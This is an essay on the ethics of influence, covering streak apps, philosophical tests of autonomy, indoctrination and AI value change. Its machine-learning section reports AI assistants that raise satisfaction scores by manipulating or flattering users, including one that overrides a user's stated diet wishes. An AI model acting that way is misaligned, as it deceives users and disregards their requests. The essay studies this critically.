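# Building a person's capacities or installing preferences: influence in education and habit formation

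## Two ways to influence a person

Teachers, parents, advertisers, doctors and software designers all change how other people think and act. Some of their influence is *capacity-building*, which leaves a person better able to reason, reflect, choose or act without the influencer. Some is *preference-installing*, which gives her a particular want, value or habit without working through her own judgement. The difference matters in the philosophy of education, in psychology and in public policy, and it has become a practical concern for people who build AI tutors, coaches and advisers.

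### A running app

A running app can teach its user to plan her training. It explains why an easy day should follow a hard one, has her draft next week's runs, and asks how tired she feels before it shows her heart rate. The same app can also count the days she has run without a break, show the total at the top of the screen, and send a reminder at nine in the evening when the count is about to reset to zero. She runs either way. After deleting the app a year later, she would still know how to train if it had taught her to plan, but she might lose her reason to run if it had mainly given her a streak to protect.

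Judging one's own fatigue is a skill that remains useful even with a sports watch. According to the review *Integrative Proposals of Sports Monitoring*, devices measure different parts of an athlete's condition separately, while her own sense of readiness combines psychological, biomechanical and physiological signals into one judgement.

Experiments have also isolated the motivating effect of a streak. Silverman and Barasch (2022), in *On or Off Track*, ran seven studies of what happens when an app logs repeated behaviour. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, the researchers' own account for general readers, describes one in which everybody did three strength exercises, logged them, and then did a fourth. Some participants then learned that the app had not logged the fourth. Among those whose log showed an unbroken streak, 66.23% chose another strength exercise over a different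 type, compared with 57.86% of those whose log showed a break. Both groups knew they had done four in a row. Only the display differed, so fitness or a taste for strength training cannot explain the gap. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a logged streak becomes a goal in itself. The effect is modest, about eight percentage points on a single choice, and most people in both groups continued with strength exercises.

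The change may be harder to notice when it happens over months. In *It's like a toxic relationship*, a study of people who wear activity trackers, participants had often bought the device because it suited exercise habits or values they already had, and only later felt pressure to meet its goals.

### Preference, capacity, habit, autonomy, manipulation

A *preference* is a subjective comparison that ranks one thing above another, as when a runner would rather run at six than sleep until seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes changes that come through beliefs from changes in what a person basically values. Someone who learns that fluoride prevents cavities may come to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference if she stops believing it. Her tastes can also change without her learning any new fact, as when she grows tired of her usual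 mustard. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences by depth into short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they should be allowed to change. A smoker may prefer not to want cigarettes. A runner may be happy for an app to persuade her to run further, but not for it to make her feel guilty. *Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference or habit she has.

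A *capacity* is something a person can do when she chooses to, such as planning a week of training or finding the hole in an argument. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* defines a *habit*, by contrast, as a link between a cue and a behaviour, learned through repetition, so that meeting the cue triggers an impulse to act. A habit can persist after it stops being useful or wanted. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* gives the example of a driver who shifts gears with little thought and still makes the old responses when first driving an automatic car.

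*Autonomy* is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions that theorists attach to it. Competency conditions cover rational thought and self-control, so a runner whose wish to train is her own but who gives in to the snooze button every morning falls short on them. Authenticity conditions require that a person's desires be in some sense her own, which rules out a disciplined runner's wish to train if it came from someone else's deceit. Building capacities mostly serves competency, while installing preferences mostly puts authenticity at risk. The match is inexact because many accounts explain authenticity through the ability to reflect on one's desires, which is itself a capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scheme for AI's effects on people and adds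 agency.

*Manipulation* has no agreed definition. It usually means influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In its running example, Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants, so he turns to guilt, exaggeration or nagging. One influential account holds that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits framing tricks well but has trouble with nagging, which everyone notices. A streak counter is also in plain view, so it is an awkward case for this account, though it could count as manipulation on a pressure account. Influence that installs preferences is a broader category than manipulation. Parents who get a toddler used to brushing her teeth install a habit, and few people would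 call that manipulation.

### Four combinations

An influence may build a capacity, install a preference, do both, or do neither. The running app can illustrate each case.

| | Installs no preference | Installs a preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds capacity** | The app explains how to space hard and easy days, and a woman who already wanted to race learns to plan her own weeks. | A daily streak teaches her to fit a run into any schedule, and she comes to want the streak for its own sake. |
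| **Builds no capacity** | The app calls out each turn of an unfamiliar route. She gets home and could not find the way again. | The app highlights an unbroken count, and she does one more session to protect it. |

The columns depend on how a preference arose, not just on whether it changed. If the app explains what rest does for muscles and the runner comes to prefer a day off after a race, her preference has changed through her own judgement, as with the fluoride, so the app has not installed it. The turn-by-turn directions are harmless in themselves, but a runner who always relies on them may become dependent, meaning that she needs the app to navigate at all.

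Real cases often fall in the upper right. In *Look, over there! A streaker!*, Curran, Larade and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 recreational runners who had run at least a mile every day for between 100 and more than 4,500 days. The runners tracked their streaks with watches, spreadsheets, journals and apps. Most described running as automatic. When travel or a crowded day disrupted their routine, many deliberately planned around it, and some had begun to take more care over food, sleep and alcohol. One man had found it hard to train for a marathon four days a week because he could always put off a run until the next day, but with a streak he only had to decide when to run.

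The same people had also acquired a desire that could harm their health. Curran and colleagues describe their motivation as "outsourced" from running to keeping the streak. One ran with a broken toe. Another kept running after an operation and took 110 days to recover instead of about two and a half weeks. When a third runner's physiotherapist told him to stop and rest, he went to a different practitioner who would work around the streak. All 21 thought of themselves as streakers, which puts the new desire at the level of identity in Kanwal and Tran's scheme.

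How much capacity the streaks built is less certain. Several runners believed their streaks had taught them general discipline, but when they tried streaks in journalling, meditation or reading, few reported lasting success. The interviews had no comparison group, and recruiting through two Facebook groups for streak runners would tend to miss people who had given up. The interviews show that both effects can occur in one person, but not how common either is.

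### Aim, route and result

Whether the streak counter is a good or bad influence depends on whether one is judging its aim, its route or its result. The *aim* is what the influencer is trying to bring about. The *route* is how the influence works on the person, whether by reasons she can weigh, by practice, by repetition and cues, or by fear of loss. The *result* is what she can do and what she wants afterwards.

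In ordinary cases, the aim of an influence doesn't determine whether its method is sound or its result is good. A surgeon who thinks an operation is best may tell the patient that 90% survive it, rather than that 10% die, because patients agree more often when they hear the first wording. His aim is kind and the result may be good, but his method exploits the patient's sensitivity to wording. INSEAD Knowledge openly presents streaks partly as a way for companies to keep customers, yet the runners in the interviews all reported health benefits.

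Theories of manipulation based on whether influence bypasses reason are concerned with its route. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives a broader account based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent concerns the aim of the influence, covertness its route and harm its result. Incentives are considered separately because software may have no aim in the ordinary sense. A recommender system can gain from making its users more predictable even if none of its designers planned that, so a judgement based on intent alone would miss it.

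One of Irving's tactics damages Tonya's capacity while it installs a preference. He makes her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. Unlike successful nagging, this leaves her worse at deciding everything else, but an observer who checked only whether she now does what Irving wants would see no difference between the two.

### Measuring what an influence leaves behind

To find out what an influence does, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In a *randomised trial*, they assign people by chance to receive the intervention or to join a *control group*, which goes without it or gets something else. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, apart from accidental differences, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention is probably the cause. *The Effect of Wearable-Based Real-Time Feedback on Running Injuries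 and Running Performance*, a randomised trial, followed recreational runners, some of whom used a device that gave feedback as they ran. Motivation to exercise did not change significantly in either group. This suggests that not every running gadget instils a new desire, although these runners were already well motivated, so their motivation had little room to rise.

When an effect is measured matters as much as having a control group. *Effect of commercial wearables and digital behaviour change resources* reports a cluster-randomised trial, in which whole groups rather than individuals were assigned by chance, among adolescents at schools in disadvantaged areas. Six months after the programme ended, those who had received activity trackers and digital resources did less moderate-to-vigorous exercise than the control group, a difference that came from the boys. This was the opposite of the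 intended result, despite the programme's benevolent aim. The drop had not appeared immediately after the programme, so a measurement taken only then would have missed it. Its cause is unclear. The paper also cites an earlier study by Kerner and colleagues, in which adolescents' activity fell by 9.5 minutes a day after five weeks with a Fitbit, which the researchers attributed to a loss of self-directed motivation. For skills, the corresponding check is an *unassisted test*, which measures what a person can do once the tool or helper is gone.

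Studies use different scales, so researchers often state effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose scores on a test have an SD of 10 points, and tutored students average 73 while the control group averages 70. The effect is 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would score higher than about 62% of the control group. With an effect of 1 SD, she would score higher than about 84%.

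### When the score is the user's satisfaction

In machine learning, *reward* is a number that scores what a system does, and training adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase that number. Developers often derive the reward from users' clicks or ratings. A system can then increase its reward either by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

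*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than steady encouragement to eat well, so the highest-scoring policy ignores her original request and supports the bad diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and the score measures only that satisfaction, regardless of how the assistant produced it. An assistant that taught her to plan her own meals would score higher only if the lessons pleased her more.

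According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a system that selects content has this incentive only if the content affects the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect the system's score. Designers can do little about people being open to influence, but they can stop the changed opinions from affecting the score. For instance, they can reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of her actual clicks.

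Evidence from deployed chatbots suggests that this worry applies in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. That share fell well below the baseline when users had actually acted on distorted judgements or adopted distorted values, but stayed above it when they had adopted distorted beliefs. People seem to notice only some of these harms afterwards, so later ratings would correct only part of the problem.

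Developers have encountered a version of this in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, found thumbs-up signals unsuitable to train on directly, partly because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested training on the satisfaction of simulated and mixed types of users.

The trained model could still distinguish users who were at fault in a dispute from those who were not, but it became more likely to side with both groups, even with users who had explicitly asked it not to be so accommodating.

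Flattery can also come from training that doesn't use user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at each stage of their training. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and mirror their views, arose mainly while the models learned from general text and example answers, before any training on people's preferences between answers. For models like these, removing user ratings from the reward would leave much of the flattery in place.

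## When a changed preference is still the person's own

Alice ended up truly satisfied after her AI assistant soothed her out of her diet, but her satisfaction doesn't show whether the assistant treated her fairly. Philosophers have looked for better signs that a changed preference is still the person's own. Some consider whether she approves of the preference, others how she acquired it, and others whether she has the skills to examine and revise it.

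### Approval

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts who will take the drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and experiences it as an outside force, while the willing addict is glad to have it. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that the willing addict isn't free to want otherwise either, but he has made the craving his own by endorsing it.

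Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but later writers applied his model to autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's influential version has two conditions, which Vice (1999) sets out in *Personal Autonomy*: a person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and no influence may make that process "in some way alien to the individual". The core of both views is an endorsement test, by which a preference is a person's own if, on reflection, she approves of having it.

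A person's approval of a changed preference may not show that the preference is their own, because an influencer can install the approval too. Alfred Mele, who writes on free will and self-control, imagined two women, Ann and Beth. In the short version in Metz's *Unlearning Agency* (2025), Ann is a workaholic and Beth leads a balanced life, until manipulators replace Beth's desires, hopes and preferences overnight with Ann's. The next morning Beth wants to work all day and approves of wanting to, because the values she would have used to object are gone. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, since the manipulators could have installed that as well, along with any further level of approval.

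The manipulators also don't have to damage Beth's ability to reflect. Weimer (2009) notes in *Beyond History* that they can make the new values so central to her identity that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judges the values themselves. Ann and Beth now have matching minds, so a test based only on a person's present state must produce the same result for both. Yet most people want to say that only Ann's devotion to work is her own.

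Frankfurt resisted that intuition. He allowed that someone else may be responsible for a person's having free will, in a passage that Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. Cyr defends him by pointing out that nobody chooses the character she starts life with, so if acting from an unchosen character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. Talbert reaches a similar conclusion about blame: if a manipulated woman injures a man out of malice, she really does bear him ill will, and he can reasonably resent it wherever it came from.

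These arguments are mainly about whether to hold Beth responsible for what she does next. One can hold her responsible and still think the manipulators wronged her by changing what she wants. Beth also differs from a small child in a way that Cyr's point about starting characters doesn't remove. The manipulators bypassed her settled standards, whereas a small child, who cannot yet endorse anything, has none to bypass.

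### History

The political philosopher John Christman added to the test how the person came to have the desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original conditions from 1991. Under these conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must also not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

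A later version, in Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, depends on how the person would react to learning where the desire came from. Suppose a woman remains devoted to revolutionary politics only because kidnappers once tortured her, and she has suppressed the memory. If learning this would make her disavow her politics, she is not autonomous with respect to them. Christman has a strong reaction in mind, in which she would feel the trait as a constraint, want to be rid of it and resist its effects. Disliking the past isn't enough, since someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out.

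This history test depends on how a person would react, so it also covers people who have never thought about the matter. A woman fails it if she could reflect on her desires but never does, and would be appalled if she did.

Mele's objection to the 1991 version was that a good history doesn't guarantee self-government later. He described an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. She succeeds. Later she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and tries to get rid of the craving, but she can't. The craving has a good history, but she now has it against her own best judgement. Weimer quotes Mele's resulting condition that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or, if she can't, does not rationally judge that it would be best to. A runner who freely starts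 a streak could fail this condition two years later if she thinks she should stop and finds that she can't.

On Mele's later account, a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values. This account gives a reason to treat Beth differently from Ann that doesn't depend on what Beth now thinks.

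Christman's later version does depend on what Beth now thinks, and Weimer argues that it will therefore struggle with cases like hers. If Beth were told exactly what happened to her, she would compare her old life with her new one by Ann's standards, and she might well be grateful. Christman has a partial answer, since he rules out reflection under influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves a person few chances to raise questions. Beth's new values arguably guarantee the result too. But a woman whose parents raised her to prize honesty will almost certainly approve of that upbringing, and few people would deny that her honesty is her own. To distinguish her from Beth, Christman has to say which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, which is close to the question he set out to answer.

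Christman also takes seriously the worry about how far to trust reflection. He imagines a woman telling her spouse of many years at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. The announcement may shake the marriage even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. He also cites Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is in love with his cousin while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, he persuades himself that his jealousy is only friendly concern for a relative, although his unexamined feeling was more authentic.

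### Competence

The feminist philosopher Diana Meyers held that autonomy consists of the skills a person uses to find out what she is like, decide what she wants to be and act on that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her view with others that equate autonomy with competences rather than with identifying with one's desires. On such views, a changed preference is a person's own if she has the skills to examine and revise it.

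Real cults give us good reason to look at skills. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American group whose leader promised them a journey to Heaven by spaceship, would have passed an endorsement test. Several men were so eager for castration, which they hoped would free them of human desires, that they flipped a coin to decide who went first. Metz argues that the group harmed members by damaging their sense of themselves as people who could decide things. A notebook specified how large they should make pancakes and how to cut them. They learned to want no preferences of their own, and to distrust independent thought as a risk to their salvation. Metz calls this a "reverse agential education", and he can explain why it harmed them without showing that the group's beliefs were false.

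Beth is a harder case because her skills are intact. A defender of the competence test could argue that she has a lifetime to examine her new devotion to work, and that if she does so honestly and keeps it, it will have become hers. That seems plausible, but it means she acquires ownership only afterwards, and on the first morning she has not yet done anything to earn it.

Critics also object that the skills carry values of their own. An account that stresses rational appraisal can make the ideal person look like a detached calculator, a danger Meyers herself has written about. Christman reports the related charge that emphasizing self-re-evaluation overvalues change and instability. If the required skills include readiness to question authority, a woman who enters a convent and vows obedience scores badly for living by something she values. A teacher who trains her in those skills is then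 pressing a rival ideal on her while claiming only to build her capacities.

The charge is weaker against a low threshold than against a high one. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *basic* autonomy, a minimal status that most adults should turn out to have, from *ideal* autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. The nun needs to be able to understand her vow, notice if it is making her miserable and imagine leaving. Those abilities aren't free of values either, but people with very different ways of life could accept them. The more a programme demands beyond that minimum, the more the values it teaches need defending.

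### Working toward a value one only partly grasps

If a person judges every new preference by standards she already has, it is hard to see how she could sensibly try to acquire new standards. A student who takes a course to learn to love Greek poetry doesn't love it yet, so she cannot give that love as her reason for enrolling.

The American philosopher Agnes Callard takes up this puzzle in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017). She describes visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian and repeatedly refusing the food they had cooked. She came to think that a good guest should eat it and enjoy it, so she set about changing her tastes. Because she already valued hospitality, she could see in advance what the change was for. She calls this kind of change *self-cultivation*.

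The doctorate in Classics she began in her early twenties was different. If asked what she hoped to get from it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She struggled through thousands of pages of translation, memorised dates and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see what was valuable about this work only while doing it. She calls this *aspiration*, by which she means working to acquire a value that one so far grasps only in part.

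Valuing something, in Callard's sense, involves believing it is good, having feelings about it, tending to see it as a source of reasons to act, and sensing that these responses are warranted. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) argues that approval cannot produce all this. Someone may conclude from her other values that she ought to care about political activism, yet care about it as little as before. Callard also addresses a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the old ones, the person was already committed to it and has created nothing. If it doesn't follow, the new value seems to be something that happened to her.

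Callard's solution is to place the standard in the future. The aspirant treats the person she is trying to become as the authority on what she should value, and measures her present efforts by how closely they approach that person's view. Her present desires and ideas still cause those efforts, so nothing is caused by the future, though she can judge only later whether the efforts succeeded. Callard calls the reason she acts on *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a fuller reason to come. She can already grasp part of this reason, such as the evident pleasure a friend takes in a concert that bores her, but she will grasp the rest only if she keeps listening.

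This allows for guidance, because a teacher who can already hear what the student cannot is well placed to tell her what to listen for, and the student can rationally follow advice whose point she can't yet fully see. Callard's condition is that helpers assist the learner's own work rather than do it for her. Outside incentives meet that condition as long as the learner would drop them if they stopped helping her to value the thing itself. A streak that she keeps up for its own sake would not meet it.

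An aspirant also complicates the earlier tests. Halfway through the change, she neither identifies with the new outlook nor feels alienated from it, so it is unclear whether she would say she endorses it.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book in which Callard develops her account of aspiration, grants that she has found a real phenomenon but objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. People who take up music usually enjoy some of it from the start, and that enjoyment is an ordinary reason to continue. A more important limitation for judging influence is that Callard assumes the changes she discusses are for the better, and holds that her distinction makes sense only for changes that are. A cult recruiter can also tell a newcomer that she will see the point later. Her account explains how following a guide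 can be rational, but the newcomer still has to find out whether this guide deserves to be followed.

### Three people who come to love jazz

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays by AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann, applies this philosophy to the design of AI. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. She concludes that designers should make sure a system neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, regardless of the merits of the new value. As a starting point, Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person determined the process and whether they remained able to slow, stop or redirect it.

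Ammann illustrates the criterion with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozed off at a concert but suspected he was missing something, so he spent several weeks listening attentively until he came to appreciate the music. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and used psychological pressure and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system began recommending videos about it. A few weeks later Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books. We can suppose all three are now glad they love jazz.

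| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **History** | Passes | Fails if, away from the cult, she would recoil from jazz on learning what it did | Depends on how Finley would react to learning why the videos appeared |
| **Competence** | Passes | Fails if the cult has destroyed her trust in her own judgement | Passes, unless watching has become compulsive |
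| **Self-determination and changing course** | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Partly legitimate |

Elsa might leave the cult, learn what the drugs were for, and still love jazz. Her love of jazz would then be her own by Christman's test, but the change would still be illegitimate by Ammann's criterion. These verdicts are compatible because the first concerns whether she owns the preference now, and the second concerns what the cult did to her. People's later contentment with the result therefore doesn't excuse the method used to influence them.

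Ammann gives several reasons for hesitating over Finley: Finley had no initial inkling like Daniel's, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. The commercial interests seem the weakest reason, because they concern the company's aim, and a friend hoping to sell a spare ticket could have introduced Finley to jazz just as harmlessly. The important question is whether the system made it harder for Finley to stop or to notice anything else. The concerts and books count in Finley's favour. Once the videos had provided an inkling, Finley may have taken over and become an aspirant much like Daniel.

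The ability to change course is easier to check than authenticity, which is a large part of its appeal, but it has to be checked early. By the end, the door may be unlocked but Elsa may not want to leave, because the cult has removed that wish. Metz describes real brainwashing as slow, imperfect and resistible: many people leave, and those who stay have more and more to lose by leaving. Someone assessing Elsa's freedom in her first month could get a different answer from someone assessing it in her fifth year.

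The criterion also counts against changes that nobody can reverse partway through, even when the person chose them and would be glad of them afterwards. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow still back out, but she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk worse outcomes.

### Asking people how they may be changed

Perhaps the simplest way to find out which routes a person accepts is to ask her. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call meta-preferences about how one's preferences form *preference-change preferences*. The runner's objection to an app that makes her feel guilty is an example.

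Such answers can distinguish changes that look the same from outside. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticize technical remedies that discourage a recommender from shifting its users' tastes, because these remedies ignore whether the user welcomes the shift. One co-author dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, since he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A system that kept his tastes fixed would leave him with a preference he wants to lose.

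They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct it. This would resolve much of the problem in ordinary cases, such as whether a runner accepts reminders about her streak. But asking for consent requires the system to predict how a recommendation will change someone, and for large changes the user may not be able to judge the prediction. Daniel could have agreed to several weeks of listening, but he could not have said beforehand whether loving jazz would be worth it, because he did not yet know what loving it was like.

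People's answers also vary with the wording of the question and may conflict with what they want in the moment. Franklin and colleagues do not think the higher-order preference should always take priority. For example, a faint wish to be someone who dislikes television shouldn't automatically override a strong enjoyment of it. Philosophers sometimes try to settle such conflicts by asking what a person would want with full information and time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that this already favours calm deliberation, whereas some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

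Beth's problem applies here too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first shift a user's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her full consent, and they say nobody yet knows how easy this would be. Someone other than the influencer could ask her before the influence begins and again some months later, which would at least show whether her answer had changed. If it had, she might have been manipulated or have learned something, and we couldn't tell which from the two answers alone.

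## Teaching and indoctrination

Tests of whether a changed preference is a person's own usually apply to someone who already has standards to judge by, and a two-year-old has hardly any. Her parents choose the language she speaks, teach her what is rude and perhaps have her pray before dinner, before she can weigh any of it. They can't ask for her consent first because they are still teaching her the abilities she would need to give it, and if they waited for those abilities before teaching her anything, she would never acquire them.

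Education is therefore the hard case for the distinction between building capacities and installing preferences, because building capacities seems to require installing some preferences. Teaching that goes wrong here is usually called *indoctrination*. According to Lang's *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (2007), the word was a synonym for education until a decade or two into the twentieth century. In 1909 the American educator Ellwood Cubberley wrote approvingly of schools that "implant" an Anglo-Saxon conception of law and order in immigrants' children. The word became a criticism with the Progressive education movement of John Dewey, who complained that authoritarian schools bred docility. Lang argues that the modern concept presupposes the liberal ideal of the independent individual. If so, the concept can't serve as a neutral standard in disputes with people who reject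 that ideal.

### Four accounts of indoctrination

Philosophers who use "indoctrination" as a criticism disagree about what makes it wrong. In 1964 John Wilson argued that the fault lies in the content, so a teacher indoctrinates when the beliefs she passes on lack rational support. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, describes a popular version of this view on which the content must be an ideology, meaning a worldview made up of connected values and rigid beliefs about how things are or should be. Democracy is an ideology in this sense, so an ordinary civics lesson on why citizens should be able to vote out their government would be indoctrination. One could restrict the charge to false or unjustified ideologies, but then somebody has to know which ideologies are false or unjustified. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare objected that Wilson's test assumes that there is a right doctrine and that the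 teacher "is the man who knows what it is". Thomas Green added that a teacher can indoctrinate pupils even with true beliefs, in which case the pupils won't know that what they believe is true.

Green's point suggests defining indoctrination by its method instead. A teacher would then be indoctrinating when she gets pupils to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally. Hare's counterexample was the multiplication table, which children learn by rote but which is not usually called indoctrination. One Catholic educator, W. I. McGucken, did call it that in 1937, and saw nothing wrong with teaching religion the same way. The account also misses some clear cases. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that flagrant indoctrinators use plenty of arguments. A religious school may teach its pupils several proofs of God's existence and a rebuttal to every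 standard objection. These pupils can argue fluently for the doctrine, but they seem no less indoctrinated than pupils who merely recite it.

According to Ivan Snook, a teacher indoctrinates if he intends his pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". Drilling multiplication is therefore not indoctrination, since the teacher would be happy for a pupil to check seven times eight by counting. But a sincere teacher in a closed community, who has never heard the other side, may think her pupils are following the evidence. She does not have the intention Snook describes, yet her pupils may end up as closed-minded as a zealot's. John White, whose view Dahlbeck (2021) summarises in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, would say that the policymakers above her are the indoctrinators and that she is one of their victims. This explanation works if somebody planned the system to prevent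 reflection, but an old tradition may have developed without anyone planning it.

The remaining account defines indoctrination by its outcome. Callan and Arena hold that teaching is indoctrination when it produces closed-minded belief, whatever the teacher intended. People believe something closed-mindedly when they are too emotionally attached to its truth to be able or willing to give due regard to reasons against it. Ranalli describes an awkward case for this account, in which pupils learn that the Earth is round, never hear the flat-earthers' arguments and dismiss them out of hand. The pupils are dogmatic, but their teacher seems to have done nothing wrong, and staging a debate would have misled them about how settled the question is. A defender of the account could call this harmless indoctrination, or could reply that the pupils are merely uninformed and that nothing in the case makes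 them emotionally attached to a round Earth.

### Three lessons

Whether each of the following lessons is indoctrination depends on which account of indoctrination one accepts. A father holds on to a biscuit until his two-year-old says thank you. A biology teacher explains evolution to fifteen-year-olds, most of whom will take the dates of the fossils on trust. A class of seven-year-olds stands facing the flag every morning and recites a pledge of allegiance.

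| Account | Saying thank you | Evolution | Pledge of allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | No. Hardly anyone disputes it. | No, though creationist parents would disagree. | Yes, if loyalty to a nation is part of an ideology. |
| **Method** | Yes. He withholds the biscuit and gives no reason. | No if she teaches the evidence, yes if pupils only memorise the conclusion. | Yes. The children repeat words they barely understand. |
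| **Intention** | Unclear, since he is not teaching a belief. | No, if she would want them to change their minds should the evidence change. | Yes, if the school wants loyalty whatever they later learn about the country. |
| **Outcome** | No, if she can later adapt the habit or drop it. | Only for pupils who would refuse to consider a serious challenge. | It differs from child to child, and nobody knows for years. |

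The father's lesson fits the table badly because most of these accounts are about beliefs, and he is training a behaviour. Wilson called the shaping of behaviour or feeling *conditioning* to distinguish it from indoctrination. Wareham (2024), in *Noncognitive religious influence and initiation in Tillson's Children, Religion and the Ethics of Influence*, accepts the distinction but argues that conditioning can wrong a child too. She uses Wilson's example of a man who is repelled by masturbation because of his conditioning, even though he says he knows it is perfectly all right. Examining only his beliefs would not reveal the problem.

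Most people would still say the father has not harmed his daughter, because she will later understand what thanking people is for and can then decide how to do it. That defence depends on an explanation of how trained behaviour becomes something she understands.

### Reason through habit

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters gave this problem its best-known form in a 1963 paper. He argued that children are incapable of reasoned conduct during the years that shape them most, so they must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, explains that Peters relied on psychologists such as Jean Piaget, who held that giving young children reasons for rules has very little effect because they see rules as external and unalterable. Parents therefore have to instil habits without stunting the reasoning that should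 later take over. Peters called this the paradox of moral education. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that it isn't a logical paradox. A well-drilled child can grow up to think for herself without contradiction, but how this happens still needs to be explained.

Peters answered that habits can be intelligent. Abdullayeva gives the example of taking off one's shoes at the front door. One person does it blindly, because that is what people do. Another does it just as automatically but knows that it keeps the floor clean, so she would leave her shoes on if there were broken glass in the hall. If parents instil habits of the second sort, the child can use reason to decide when to depart from them. Abdullayeva objects that this covers only half of autonomy. The child may understand a rule's purpose, but it came from her parents, and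 Peters has not shown what would make it her own.

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, reconstructs an older answer from Aristotle, who distinguished "the that", knowing that an act is just or noble, from "the because", understanding why. A child starts with neither. Her mother tells her that it is fair to share her toys and makes sure that she shares them. At first she takes the fairness on trust. With practice she comes to enjoy sharing because it is fair, and Burnyeat argues that she has then learned for herself that it is good, in a way that someone who has only been told so has not, and so has "the that". Later, explanation gives her "the because" and also corrects and completes her sense of which acts are fair.

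On this reading, habituation already gives a child some knowledge. She acquires a judgement and a way of feeling along with the behaviour, so she has something to reason about when she is old enough. She resembles Callard's aspirant, who works toward a value she only partly grasps, except that the child did not choose to begin.

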